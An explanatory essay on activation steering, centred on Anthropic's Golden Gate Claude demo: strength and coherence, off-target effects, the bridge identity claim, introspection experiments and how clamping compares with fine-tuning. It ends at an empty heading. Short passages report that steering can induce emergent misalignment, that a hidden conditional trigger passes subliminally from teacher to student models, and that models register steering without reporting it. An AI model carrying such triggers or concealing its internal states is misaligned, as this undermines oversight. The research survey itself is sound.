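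At strengths where the text stays readable, an answer about the bridge can mention fog, cables, tolls and orange paint, because many related words are likely at once. At higher strengths, fewer words are likely. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues pushed real models very hard towards joy, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", regardless of which word the sentence needed. When they pushed towards mathematics, the tokens included "algebra" and "Pythagorean".

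In a second result, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the push in a real model becomes extremely strong, the scores for the next token approach fixed values that depend only on the push's direction. This happens because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. If the push is enormous, the rescaled vector consists almost entirely of the push and retains little of the original text. A question about pretzels and one about rugby would then get the same output. The proof makes no assumption about where the direction comes from, so it should apply to a clamped SAE feature too.

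In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the typical size of the stream at layer 15 was about 15. If the push is at right angles to everything else in the stream, a push of half that size leaves the original content at 89% of its former size after rescaling. A push of 47.7, ten times the feature's highest activation, leaves it at 30%, and a push of 150 leaves it at 10%. These percentages come from simple geometry and don't predict exactly when a model loses track of the question, but they show how quickly the question's signal to the later layers weakens as the push grows.

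Taimeskhanov and colleagues also worked out how much steering harms general performance, which they measured by how well the model predicts ordinary text. When the strength is near zero, the harm grows with its square, so doubling a weak push makes the harm four times as large. Any steering therefore does some harm, though a weak push may do too little to notice. They confirmed the pattern on a million tokens of web text in eleven models, from a small GPT to models with several billion parameters. In the same models, a judge checked sampled answers for three of the concepts, and the results mostly followed the predicted S-curve. The exceptions included cases where the most likely token became a dash or a full stop.

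The simplified model is very different from Claude. Each of its texts contains a single concept, and each concept is a fixed set of words. The main patterns still appeared in all the real models the researchers tested. They left SAE features to future work, but an SAE feature produced a similar rise and fall in the Eiffel Tower experiment.

Individual features can still depart from the pattern. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen raised the strength of several features in Qwen3-1.7B step by step. The effect of a feature for humans creating art grew steadily over the whole range. At high strength, the text broke down with a feature for metaphysical questions, so the feature's effect only seemed to reverse.

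Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results also show that the start of the collapse is easy to miss. The usual automatic checks look for loops and abnormal lengths. In some of their experiments, those checks found no broken answers, although the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. A study that relies on such checks will overestimate how strong the clamp can be before the answers become unreadable.

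### How much strength Claude could take

Anthropic's own paper on Claude 3 Sonnet gives a rougher picture, because it reports chosen demonstrations rather than a systematic series of strengths. At around a hundred times a feature's maximum, Templeton and colleagues saw nonsense, including one token repeated indefinitely. Below that, the strength they needed varied by feature. At three times its maximum, the feature for code errors made the model invent an error message for a correct program. The model normally advised walking to a grocery store down the street, but with the feature for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum, it advised walking across a bridge to get there.

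Five months after the demo, Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which tests 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet at nine strengths from −20 to 20. Most of the features are connected with social bias or politics. The post refers to the earlier paper for the method, so a strength of 5 probably means five times a feature's maximum. At each strength, the researchers gave the model MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and PubMedQA, a test on biomedical research.

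Accuracy held up reasonably well at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features on MMLU and for most of them on PubMedQA. The researchers called it a "sweet spot", within which they could steer the model without much harm to its abilities.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) objects that a steady test score shows only that steering hasn't damaged the model, not that it has had any effect. The scores may have held because the features had little influence. This is true of the test scores, but Anthropic also measured the intended effects. Within the same range, a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers to multiple-choice questions by 50%. The objection is stronger for other features. Turning a feature about immigrants taking jobs from −5 to 5 changed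 the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

Ronge and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B and found no single strength that suited every feature. On their scale, a coefficient of 2 was enough to change a favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, while they used 10 for a feature about sadness and 15 for one about phrases such as "would have". Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic output in early layers, and had little effect in late ones.

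Changing a feature's strength also changed answers on subjects with no obvious connection to it. In Anthropic's study, raising the anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, far more than the immigration feature did. A feature for gender bias awareness increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Anthropic called these off-target effects. They occurred within the range where general test scores were stable, so stable scores do not rule out shifts in answers on unrelated subjects.

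Ordinary instructions also had off-target effects. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when the researchers told it to hold generally pro-abortion-rights views, and 51.45% of the time when they told it to hold generally anti-abortion views. The off-target effects may come partly from associations between political opinions that the model learned from text, which both methods would bring out.

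*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) reproduces three replies to a request to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered several endings, using both "he" and "she". With the gender-bias feature at 5, it completed the sentence with "she" and added a paragraph about women and men in nursing. At 12, which is beyond the stable range, it ignored the sentence and wrote about the shortage of men in elementary teaching, though the reply was still almost entirely grammatical.

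### Why Claude stayed readable at ten times the maximum

The small Llama model did best with its feature clamped at about twice the feature's highest activation, and it wrote gibberish above roughly four times. Claude answered a question in fluent English with its feature clamped at ten times its highest activation, and nobody has explained why the two models differ.

Part of the contrast between Claude and Llama may come from what people count as breaking. The pretzel recipe is fluent, but a judge would probably have scored it low for following the instruction. Anthropic's test scores also fell at factors above 5. At ten times the maximum, Claude was probably well outside the range in which it worked normally, even though its sentences were still coherent. But this doesn't explain why Llama stopped producing sentences at all at a much lower multiple.

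The unit of measurement may explain more of the difference. A multiple of a feature's maximum doesn't show how large the push is compared with the rest of the stream. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the feature's maximum was already about a third of the stream's typical size, so ten times the maximum would have been about three times that size. If the bridge feature's maximum in Claude was only 5% of the typical size, ten times the maximum would be half the typical size, the same share that worked best in Llama. Templeton and colleagues scaled the stream so that its average squared length equalled the number of entries in the vector, but outsiders can't check the bridge feature's share because Anthropic kept the size of the model secret.

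Several papers from 2026 warn against comparing steering strengths between models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that the same raw strength is a different intervention in each model, so an apparent link between model size and ease of steering may come from the units. The problem also exists within one model. According to *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), feature directions in one public set of SAEs for Llama range in length from 0.87 to 2.14, so the same coefficient can push one feature about two and a half times as far as another.

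Measuring a push as a share of the stream's size is still imperfect, because that size can change between the prompt and the answer. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's Qwen experiments, the stream's average size was 1,577 on prompt tokens and about 840 on answer tokens. A push of 1,000 was therefore 63% of the average size while the model read the prompt and 119% while it wrote the answer.

Larger models might also tolerate steering better, but the evidence is mixed. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), researchers steered models' choice of external program. In eight instruction-trained models with at least 4 billion parameters, accuracy rose sharply over a narrow range of strengths and didn't fall at the higher strengths tested. Most smaller models needed stronger pushes, and the smallest didn't respond. This test scored a single choice, so it would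 have missed a loss of fluency in a long answer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that in longer text, Qwen3.6-27B, which has more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model, still lost coherence as a uniform push grew stronger. Two methods that controlled the change in activity more tightly did less damage.

Other possible explanations are that the bridge feature was unusually good or that Llama lacked the support of related features. The Eiffel Tower experimenter tested a version of the second explanation by steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers at once, which worked only marginally better than steering one. This counts against the suggestion, supported by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results on Qwen, that a single feature needs a high value because related features stay low. But the eight features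 may have been near-copies of one another, and Templeton and colleagues had in mind features with related meanings, such as other landmarks. The search for the best eight strengths was also noisy and may have missed a better combination.

Anthropic also gave no figure for the strength of the clamp in the public demo, so the pretzel recipe, the rugby rules and the cake that kept turning into a bridge cannot be matched to a point on the scale.

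## Why the model said it was the bridge, and whether it noticed

The main source for the model's claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge is the one exchange about its "physical form" that Templeton and colleagues printed. Anthropic quotes the model's usual reply, without the clamp, as "I have no physical form, I am an AI model".

If the model starts with its usual denial, "I have no physical form", it can't coherently go on to say that it is a bridge. The clamped model must therefore have departed from that denial within the first few words, before it reached any noun that the clamp could replace with the bridge.

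A model can stop denying that it has a body even when the amplified concept isn't a bridge. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, steered Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with 821 different concepts and asked it whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands. At one combination of layer and strength, the model said in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands. Steering in general seems to weaken a model's learned tendency to say it has no body, but that doesn't explain why Claude said it was a bridge.

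### Three explanations for the claim

One possible explanation is slot filling. A question about physical form calls for the name of a physical object, and under the clamp the most likely object is the bridge. "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" would then be the same kind of intrusion as the toll in the answer about $10, except that it occurs in a sentence beginning with "I".

Another possibility is that the clamp alters how later layers represent the facts Claude learned about itself in training, such as that it is an AI model and that Anthropic made it. Being a bridge might then become one of those facts. If so, the model's answers about itself should change together and be consistent with one another. They should give its origin as the 1930s and its material as steel, while its descriptions of other people and things remain correct.

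The clamp might also have led the model to write as a talking bridge. Language models learn from stories in which objects talk, and the AI assistant is itself a character that the model learned to write. If the clamp makes a conversation resemble one in which the bridge is talking, the model should write in the bridge's voice as well as describe the bridge's body as its own. It could still retain the information that Claude is an AI model, just as a novelist knows facts that a narrator doesn't.

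A few questions to the clamped model would help to separate these accounts:

| Test | Slot filling | Changed self-description | Speaking bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is my sister's physical form?" | The bridge | A human body | A human body |
| "Which company trained you?" | Anthropic | None, or the bridge's builders | None, or the bridge's builders |
| "What is Claude 3 Sonnet's physical form?" | The bridge | The bridge | None, it is an AI model |
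| Signal for the assistant character in later layers | Unchanged | Unchanged | Weaker |

The predictions hold only for a clamp just strong enough to produce the identity claim. A stronger clamp would put the bridge in every answer, and the columns would look alike. No one seems to have published these tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, so the evidence is indirect.

riceissa's transcript, in which the model twice gave its name as Claude, favours slot filling. If the demo's clamp was as strong as the paper's, a model with a stable new self-description should have called itself the bridge there too. Training had supplied Claude with a well-practised answer to "who are you?", though this protection isn't absolute, since the small Llama model with an amplified Eiffel Tower answered the same question by claiming to be a large metal structure.

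*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study of whether models notice steering, describes another case. Lindsey amplified the concept of vegetables in Claude Opus 4.1, a later and more capable model, and asked whether it detected an unusual thought. At high strength, the model wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Lindsey counts this as a lost sense of identity, but the model wrote as someone who eats vegetables and didn't claim to be a vegetable. If amplification simply made the model speak as the concept, it should matter less that the question was about a thought rather than a body.

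### What the model's self-related features add

Templeton and colleagues also looked for features related to how the model represents itself. One feature, which they associate with dialogue and assistants, was active on a wide range of prompts in the format that Claude's users see. They clamped it to minus two times its maximum and asked "Who are you?" The model normally replies with a paragraph about being an artificial intelligence created by Anthropic, but with the feature clamped it wrote "I am a person who is here to help you."

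This gives the speaking-bridge account a plausible mechanism, because moving the stream along one direction was enough to change who the model said it was. The new speaker still offered help, so only part of the assistant character was lost. But clamping the bridge feature doesn't change the assistant feature's own value, so a loss of the assistant character would have to arise in later layers or from the bridge text the model had already written.

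To find more such features, the researchers asked the model questions like "How do you feel?" and "What's going on in your head?", and discarded features that were also active on a question about the weather. What remained was an odd collection. It included features for:

- ghosts, souls and angels
- AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity
- being trapped or confined
- employees in service jobs
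- people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it
- fictional characters who discover that they are fictional

The model seems to build its description of itself from general concepts that it also uses for robots, spirits and shop staff. An artificially strong bridge feature could join that mix, which makes it easier to imagine how the self-description could change. But an active feature is poor evidence that the model identifies with the concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that the model might use features about emotions to say that it has none, and a feature about dangerous AI to explain that it was trained to be harmless.

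Slot filling combined with a loosened denial needs the fewest assumptions and fits the long transcript best. This explanation is incomplete if the model, when asked who built it, would have named the bridge's builders, but there is no record of anyone asking.

### Noticing after the fact

Golden Gate Claude mostly wrote about the bridge as if nothing were wrong. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* describes an exception. When a user asked for an apple pie recipe that left out the bridge, the model gave a few steps, then wrote that the orange bridge would come into view after 30 minutes of baking. It started a new paragraph with "Whoops, let me start over" and then wrote that it had no valid way to picture making an apple pie while leaving out the Golden Gate Bridge.

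That last remark is close to a correct description of the clamp. But the model had already mentioned the bridge to a user who had asked for no bridge, and anyone reading the reply could have noticed the problem in the same way.

According to Transformer, exchanges like this one led Lindsey to wonder whether a model could detect the odd activity itself, not only the odd sentence it produced. He calls detecting the activity itself introspective awareness and sets four conditions for it. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate. The description must depend on that state, so that a different state would produce a different description. The model must not have inferred the state from its own written output. It must also have registered the state before putting it into words. The apple pie remark fails the third condition, and Lindsey's own example of a failure is almost the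 same, a steered model that recognizes its obsession after a few sentences.

### Asking models whether they notice a thought

Lindsey's main experiment avoids the problem by asking for a yes or no before the concept appears in the text. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activity and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

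For each of 50 random words, he recorded the model's activity on the request "Tell me about" that word and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a direction. He added this direction to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the answer. Another Claude model judged a trial successful if the tested model wrote coherently, said it detected a thought before naming the concept, and named the right one.

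With the injection at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse, including Claude 3 Sonnet, the model behind the bridge demo. Without an injection, none of the commercial Claude models he tested reported a thought in 100 trials.

The model detected the concept only within a narrow range of strengths. It did best at strengths of 2 and 4. These are multiples of the concept's direction and can't be converted into multiples of a feature's maximum. At lower strengths, the model usually reported nothing. At higher ones, the concept took over the answer, as in the vegetable example, and eventually the text became garbled. The model therefore reported the concept best at strengths below those that make it most obvious to a reader.

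Two kinds of failure look much like Golden Gate Claude's behavior. With the concept of the ocean injected, Opus 4.1 wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With "amphitheaters" injected at a later layer, it repeated the apple pie pattern within one sentence. It began to deny any injection, wrote that its state felt like its typical amphitheaters, stopped to call that odd, and only then reported the thought.

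Lindsey tested some mundane explanations. To check whether the injections just made the model say yes more often, he asked it unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the injections didn't increase its yes answers. He also checked whether the model said yes because that let it talk about the concept. When he changed the prompt so that it could name a concept of its choice whether it answered yes or no, it still detected the injection in 9 of 50 trials. Random directions worked much less well. They had to be as long as a concept's direction at strength 8 to work, and even then the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials.

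These results depended on telling the model what to look for, which nobody had done with Golden Gate Claude. When Lindsey left out that explanation and asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the results were much weaker. Injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model was aware of the concept.

Another experiment, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, may explain why a steered model so rarely disowns what it writes. Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it apologized and called the word an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread into its activity before that word, it often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word didn't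 have this effect.

In the demo, the bridge signal was present at every token, so each mention of the bridge followed activity that matched it. If Claude 3 Sonnet used a similar check, those mentions would have passed it and been treated as intended. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest slightly past the middle layer, close to the relative depth at which Anthropic clamped the bridge feature. But Opus 4.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet are different models, and nobody has run this experiment with the bridge feature.

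### What the model detects

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the main experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open models. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). At the best layer, Qwen detected an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%. But at every layer, both models detected the injection and also named the right concept in at most 14% of their coherent answers.

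Three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "water" or "ship" for "ocean".

From this, Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They attribute the correct names to the steering itself, which tends to make a model talk about the injected concept. Two further results support this explanation. The models named the concept correctly far less often when the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, so that they wrote their answers unsteered. Correct guesses also came later in the answers than wrong ones, as though the steering took time to overcome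 the tendency to say "apple".

Lindsey had already allowed for much of this. He thought that a steered model would naturally talk about the injected concept, and that the interesting step was noticing that a concept had been injected. One mechanism he proposed responds when activity differs from what would be expected in context. For Golden Gate Claude, this would mean that even if it had sensed a disturbance, it would have had no separate way to tell that the disturbance was about a bridge, and would have written "bridge" for the same reason it did in recipes.

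The evidence for detection is weaker than the headline rates suggest. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself, which suggests a bias towards answering yes to questions of this kind. At a layer where these rates differed, steering still led it to agree in 16% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At such layers, Qwen said yes more often about its own injected thoughts than to any of these control questions, so Lederman and Mahowald think some real detection remains, though the effect is smaller than 54%.

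There is also evidence that a model can register steering without reporting it. When Qwen and Llama coherently denied an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in unsteered runs, and later layers then suppressed this. So if a steered model doesn't mention the steering, that is weak evidence that nothing in it registered the steering. This applies to the many answers in which Golden Gate Claude talked about the bridge without saying that anything was unusual.

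In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection was strongest when the model spoke as its trained assistant character. They attribute the ability largely to the training that follows the initial learning from text. This suggests that the two puzzles about the bridge are connected, since a clamp strong enough to push the model out of its assistant character may also weaken its ability to notice the clamp. Lindsey's strongest injections produced both effects, but no one has tested whether the first causes the second.

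On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a post about Lindsey's study, objected that an injected signal comes from outside the model's normal processes. Noticing it might be like noticing a tap on the shoulder, which doesn't prove that a person can also sense their own heartbeat. This is a good objection to conclusions about introspection in general, but it has less force for Golden Gate Claude, because the clamp on the bridge feature was also imposed from outside.

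### Models that interrupt themselves

The model broke off its apple pie answer and started again without being asked. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports how often this happens. The researchers gave five open models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered each answer with an SAE feature unrelated to the request. A judge model looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt. At the steering strengths the researchers chose, first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

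In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered the probability question while a feature for body positions was amplified. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability that still included a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, and the feature stayed amplified throughout.

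Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models restarted successfully in less than 1% of theirs. The judge found no restarts in 7,892 answers generated without steering. Size may explain the difference between the models, but they also differed in design and training.

To look for a mechanism, the researchers searched for features that distinguished questions paired with their own answers from shuffled pairs, and found 26. Holding these at zero cut the share of answers with repeated attempts by about 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Switching off random features with similar activity didn't reduce successful restarts. The 26 features therefore contribute to the behaviour, but most restarts still happened without them. About half were more active on off-topic text and half less active, so they don't look like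 a single detector for going off topic.

Off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, so a restart doesn't show that the model sensed the interference. In a control experiment, the researchers copied the beginnings of derailed answers into an unsteered Llama and let it continue. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. Steering also made restarts less effective. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, but only about half of the steered model's did.

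Golden Gate Claude's restarts fit this well. The model could read that it had put a bridge in a pie, but the clamp affected its next attempt just as it had affected the first. The cake recipe that the model kept correcting was probably another example.

The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. The researchers compared three kinds of steered text from 447 successful recoveries. Steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with nothing before it, 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 when it followed the actual restarts. On-topic text therefore helps keep a steered model on topic, but it doesn't account for the whole effect. Selection could explain part of the remaining gap, because the comparison used only successful recoveries. The researchers also suggest that the wording of a correction may help more than ordinary on-topic text, or that the act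 of correcting may engage other parts of the model.

When Llama was told to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the share of its answers with restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, but the restarts weren't much more successful. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts without improving their success rate. A model can evidently learn to write "wait, that's not right" without getting better at correcting its mistakes, so "Whoops, let me start over" is weak evidence that Golden Gate Claude was monitoring itself.

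### Obsession and intrusive thoughts

People immediately used psychiatric language, and models have used some of it themselves. When researchers injected the concept of betrayal, Opus 4.1 wrote that it was experiencing something that "feels like an intrusive thought", and the publication Transformer took its headline from that reply. Lindsey warns that researchers can verify only whether the model detected an injection and named the right concept. The rest may be embellishment prompted by the instructions, which had already mentioned injecting thoughts into the model's mind.

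"Obsession" also covers two different conditions. A bridge enthusiast enjoys the subject and seeks it out, while a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder has unwanted thoughts and tries to suppress them. Golden Gate Claude wrote in both styles, declaring in one conversation that it would never tire of the bridge's beauty and struggling in another to keep the bridge out of a cake. The same clamp can apparently produce either style, depending on what the user asks for, so neither is good evidence of an underlying attitude.

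Golden Gate Claude's fixation on the bridge most resembles an unwanted thought in that effort doesn't remove it. Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while not thinking about a given word, such as aquariums. The word's signal was weaker than when he asked them to think about it, but still above its normal level. For models as for people, mentioning something to exclude it still introduces it, and every user who told Golden Gate Claude to avoid the bridge also mentioned the bridge in the prompt.

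But people can usually keep an obsession to themselves, and unclamped models can do something similar. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (July 2026) described a demonstration in which Anthropic told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence. Claude copied the sentence, while "bridge" and "California" showed up in a part of its internal activity that Anthropic calls J-space. In Lindsey's version of the task, the signal for the word Opus 4.1 was told to think about had faded to its normal level by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on the text. An active concept therefore doesn't have to appear in what a model writes. The bridge appeared in Golden Gate Claude's answers because the clamp was so strong and stayed on the whole time.

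This constancy is unlike human obsession, which has triggers, quiet periods and usually a history. The fixation also ended as soon as the software stopped applying the clamp.

In a parallel case, Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum. Claude alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for writing it, at one point calling itself a "deplorable bot". The researchers found this unnerving and thought it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". In *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, Mowshowitz found it understandable given how Anthropic had trained the model. The clamp pushes the model towards abuse, and once it has written some, its training pushes it towards condemning the abuse. These influences conflict in the sense that they pull the next word in different directions. None of these experiments was designed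 to test whether any distress accompanies that conflict.

Lederman and Mahowald make a less dramatic comparison, to an influential 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. In Lederman and Mahowald's summary, people can notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation of what it was. Opus 4.1 did much the same when it invented a reason for having said "bread". Golden Gate Claude's reasons for naming a pelican after the bridge may be another case, since the clamp would have favoured that name for any pet.

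## How training a preference into a model differs from clamping a feature

When Anthropic announced Golden Gate Claude, it contrasted the clamp with two more familiar ways of changing a model's behaviour. A system prompt adds text to every input, and could have told Claude to pretend to be a bridge. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on extra data, which Anthropic said creates "a new black box that tweaks the behavior of the old black box". Anthropic called the clamp a "precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activity.

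### How surgical the clamp was

Clamping a feature moves the residual stream along one known direction, at one layer, to a chosen value. Anyone with access to the model could reproduce the change from those facts. Fine-tuning can change billions of weights by small amounts, and nobody chooses those amounts individually or knows in advance what each change does.

The comparison to surgery fits the results less well, since surgeons also try to leave healthy tissue alone. Goyal and Daumé note that researchers have studied whether steering works far more than whether it changes only the intended property. They distinguish general specificity, meaning that fluency and unrelated abilities survive, from specificity about closely related behaviour. For example, a model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones, even when they look different from those in the test.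 Golden Gate Claude fell short on general specificity because it could no longer explain rugby, although it stayed fluent.

Anthropic described the results of its later study of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a fine-tuned model, as mixed, partly because steering also affected answers to unrelated political and social questions. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports a similar problem with steering against social stereotypes. Steering suppressed the stereotyped answers, as intended, in models that had only been through their initial training on text, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

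Steering can also do harm well beyond its target. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that some steering vectors make a model behave badly in general, an effect that researchers first associated with fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad examples. In Qwen3.5-27B, this was worst at moderate strength, and stronger steering produced less of it only because the text became incoherent. Clamping is a precise operation on the residual stream, but its effects can be diffuse because every later layer works on the result.

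### The two methods step by step

To fine-tune a model to talk about the bridge, a developer would:

1. Collect example conversations that show the desired behaviour.
2. Run the model on each example and compute the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that actually came next.
3. Work out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller, and move each weight a little in the direction that lowers it.
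4. Repeat over many examples and save the new weights.

Reinforcement learning follows a similar loop, but the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. After training, the model runs without extra software, whereas a clamp needs software that intervenes at every token for as long as someone wants the effect.

| | Clamping | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The residual stream at one layer, while the model runs | The weights, often in many layers |
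| What sets the size of the effect | A value that the researcher picks | The examples, the number of training steps and the size of each step |
| Dependence on context | The same value at every token | Can vary with the context if the examples do |
| Switching it off | Stop the software | Go back to a saved copy of the old weights |
| The rest of the model | Weights unchanged, but later layers receive altered input | Any ability that relies on the changed weights may improve or suffer |

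Fine-tuning on examples pushes a token's probability toward its frequency in those examples. At each position, the pressure on the token's score is 1 − p if the token came next in the example and −p if it didn't, where p is the model's probability for it. If "bridge" comes next in one out of ten otherwise similar examples, the net pressure fades as the model's probability for it approaches 10%, where the pressures cancel out. A clamp has no such stopping point and applies the same value however many times the model has already mentioned the bridge.

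Switching off is a smaller difference than it looks. Many developers use LoRA, and can later detach the small add-on that it trains. A LoRA add-on also makes the comparison with steering easy to write down. In its simplest form, it adds this to the output of one part of the model:

(u · x) b

Here x is the input to that part of the model, b is a direction, and u is a list of weights that determines how much of b to add. Training sets both b and u. Steering by addition replaces u · x with a fixed number, so it adds the same amount of b whatever the input. If training finds a u for which u · x is about the same on every text, the add-on behaves like a steering vector.

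### Teaching a model when a target matters

A person who loves the Golden Gate Bridge will recommend it to a visitor in San Francisco but won't mention it in a pancake recipe. Fine-tuning can teach a model this distinction because the training examples can include both situations.

The following numbers are invented, and assume that a constant push multiplies the odds of a mention by the same factor in every context. Suppose that the unaltered model mentions the bridge in 10% of answers about travel in California and in 0.01% of recipes:

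| | Travel answers that mention the bridge | Recipes that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 10% | 0.01% |
| Constant push that multiplies the odds by 81 | 90% | 0.8% |
| Constant push that multiplies the odds by 100,000 | 99.99% | 91% |
| Goal of training on examples of both kinds | 90% | 0.01% |

The weaker push raises the rate in recipes eightyfold, though few people asking for recipes would notice. The stronger push produces roughly what Golden Gate Claude's users saw. No constant push can raise the rate to 90% in travel answers without also raising it in recipes, whereas training can lower the loss on both sets of examples at once.

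Such training can instill a behavior that appears only under an arbitrary condition. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. This teacher model then wrote sequences of numbers, which contained neither names nor French, and the researchers trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on them. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names from the teacher's training, 20.2% of prompts with other female names, and none of the prompts with male names or no name.

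This is an example of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection to the trait. The student learned the rule only in part, probably because this is a very indirect way to teach, but it did learn the condition along with the behaviour.

### When training acts like a clamp

The effects of training can depend on context, but they don't always. Wang, Engels and colleagues studied cases in which a fine-tuned model generalizes surprisingly far in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). In one case, a model trained to pick the risky option in choices that never label the options as risky can afterwards describe itself as risk-seeking. In another, a model trained on the distances between an unnamed "City 12345" and other cities can then identify the city.

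Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of Google's Gemma 3 12B with LoRA. They recorded the vector that the LoRA add-on contributed at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, then measured the cosine similarity of all 780 pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Ignoring the sign, almost all the values were close to 1, so the add-on contributed nearly the same direction, or its opposite, in the Trafalgar passage as in the training example.

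This comparison leaves out the sign and size of the contribution, so it can't establish that the push was constant. Wang and colleagues therefore extracted the average direction and added a fixed amount of it to the original model. In a task where the model had to identify an unnamed mathematical function, adding the direction in early layers reproduced the fine-tuned behaviour, although the results varied more and generalized less well. Steering vectors they trained from scratch matched or outperformed LoRA on every task except one with a hidden trigger. For a model trained to play safe, the words closest to the extracted direction included "cautious" and "lowering".

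Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found the same pattern with a preference. They told a model in its system prompt that it loved, say, cats, had it write number sequences, and fine-tuned a fresh copy on 10,000 of them. They then asked the copy 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was. During training, the copy's activity shifted further along the direction in which the system prompt had shifted the first model's. Adding this learned shift to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned made it prefer the animal too. Undoing only the shift along the prompt's direction in the fine-tuned copy removed more than half of the preference.

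The effect of ordinary steering predicted which preferences a model could pick up from training on the numbers. Across 16 animals in a Qwen model, the correlation between the effect of steering and the effect of training was 0.75. Neither steering nor training had any effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. For simple preferences like these, fine-tuning may largely install a weak clamp.

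Blank and colleagues also trained students on the output of models they had steered, and the students learned the steering vector even when it was random or came from a randomly chosen SAE feature. A copy of Claude 3 Sonnet fine-tuned on Golden Gate Claude's conversations might therefore learn something like the clamp in its weights, though nobody has reported trying this.

The resemblance to a clamp in all of these results may partly reflect the training method. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which restricts training to simple changes. When Blank and colleagues let training change all the weights, the students learned the vector less reliably and didn't pick up the preference from the numbers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train only steering vectors, which achieved a large part of the improvement in reasoning that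 full fine-tuning brings. This doesn't show that full fine-tuning works by learning a steering vector.

### What a constant vector can and cannot do

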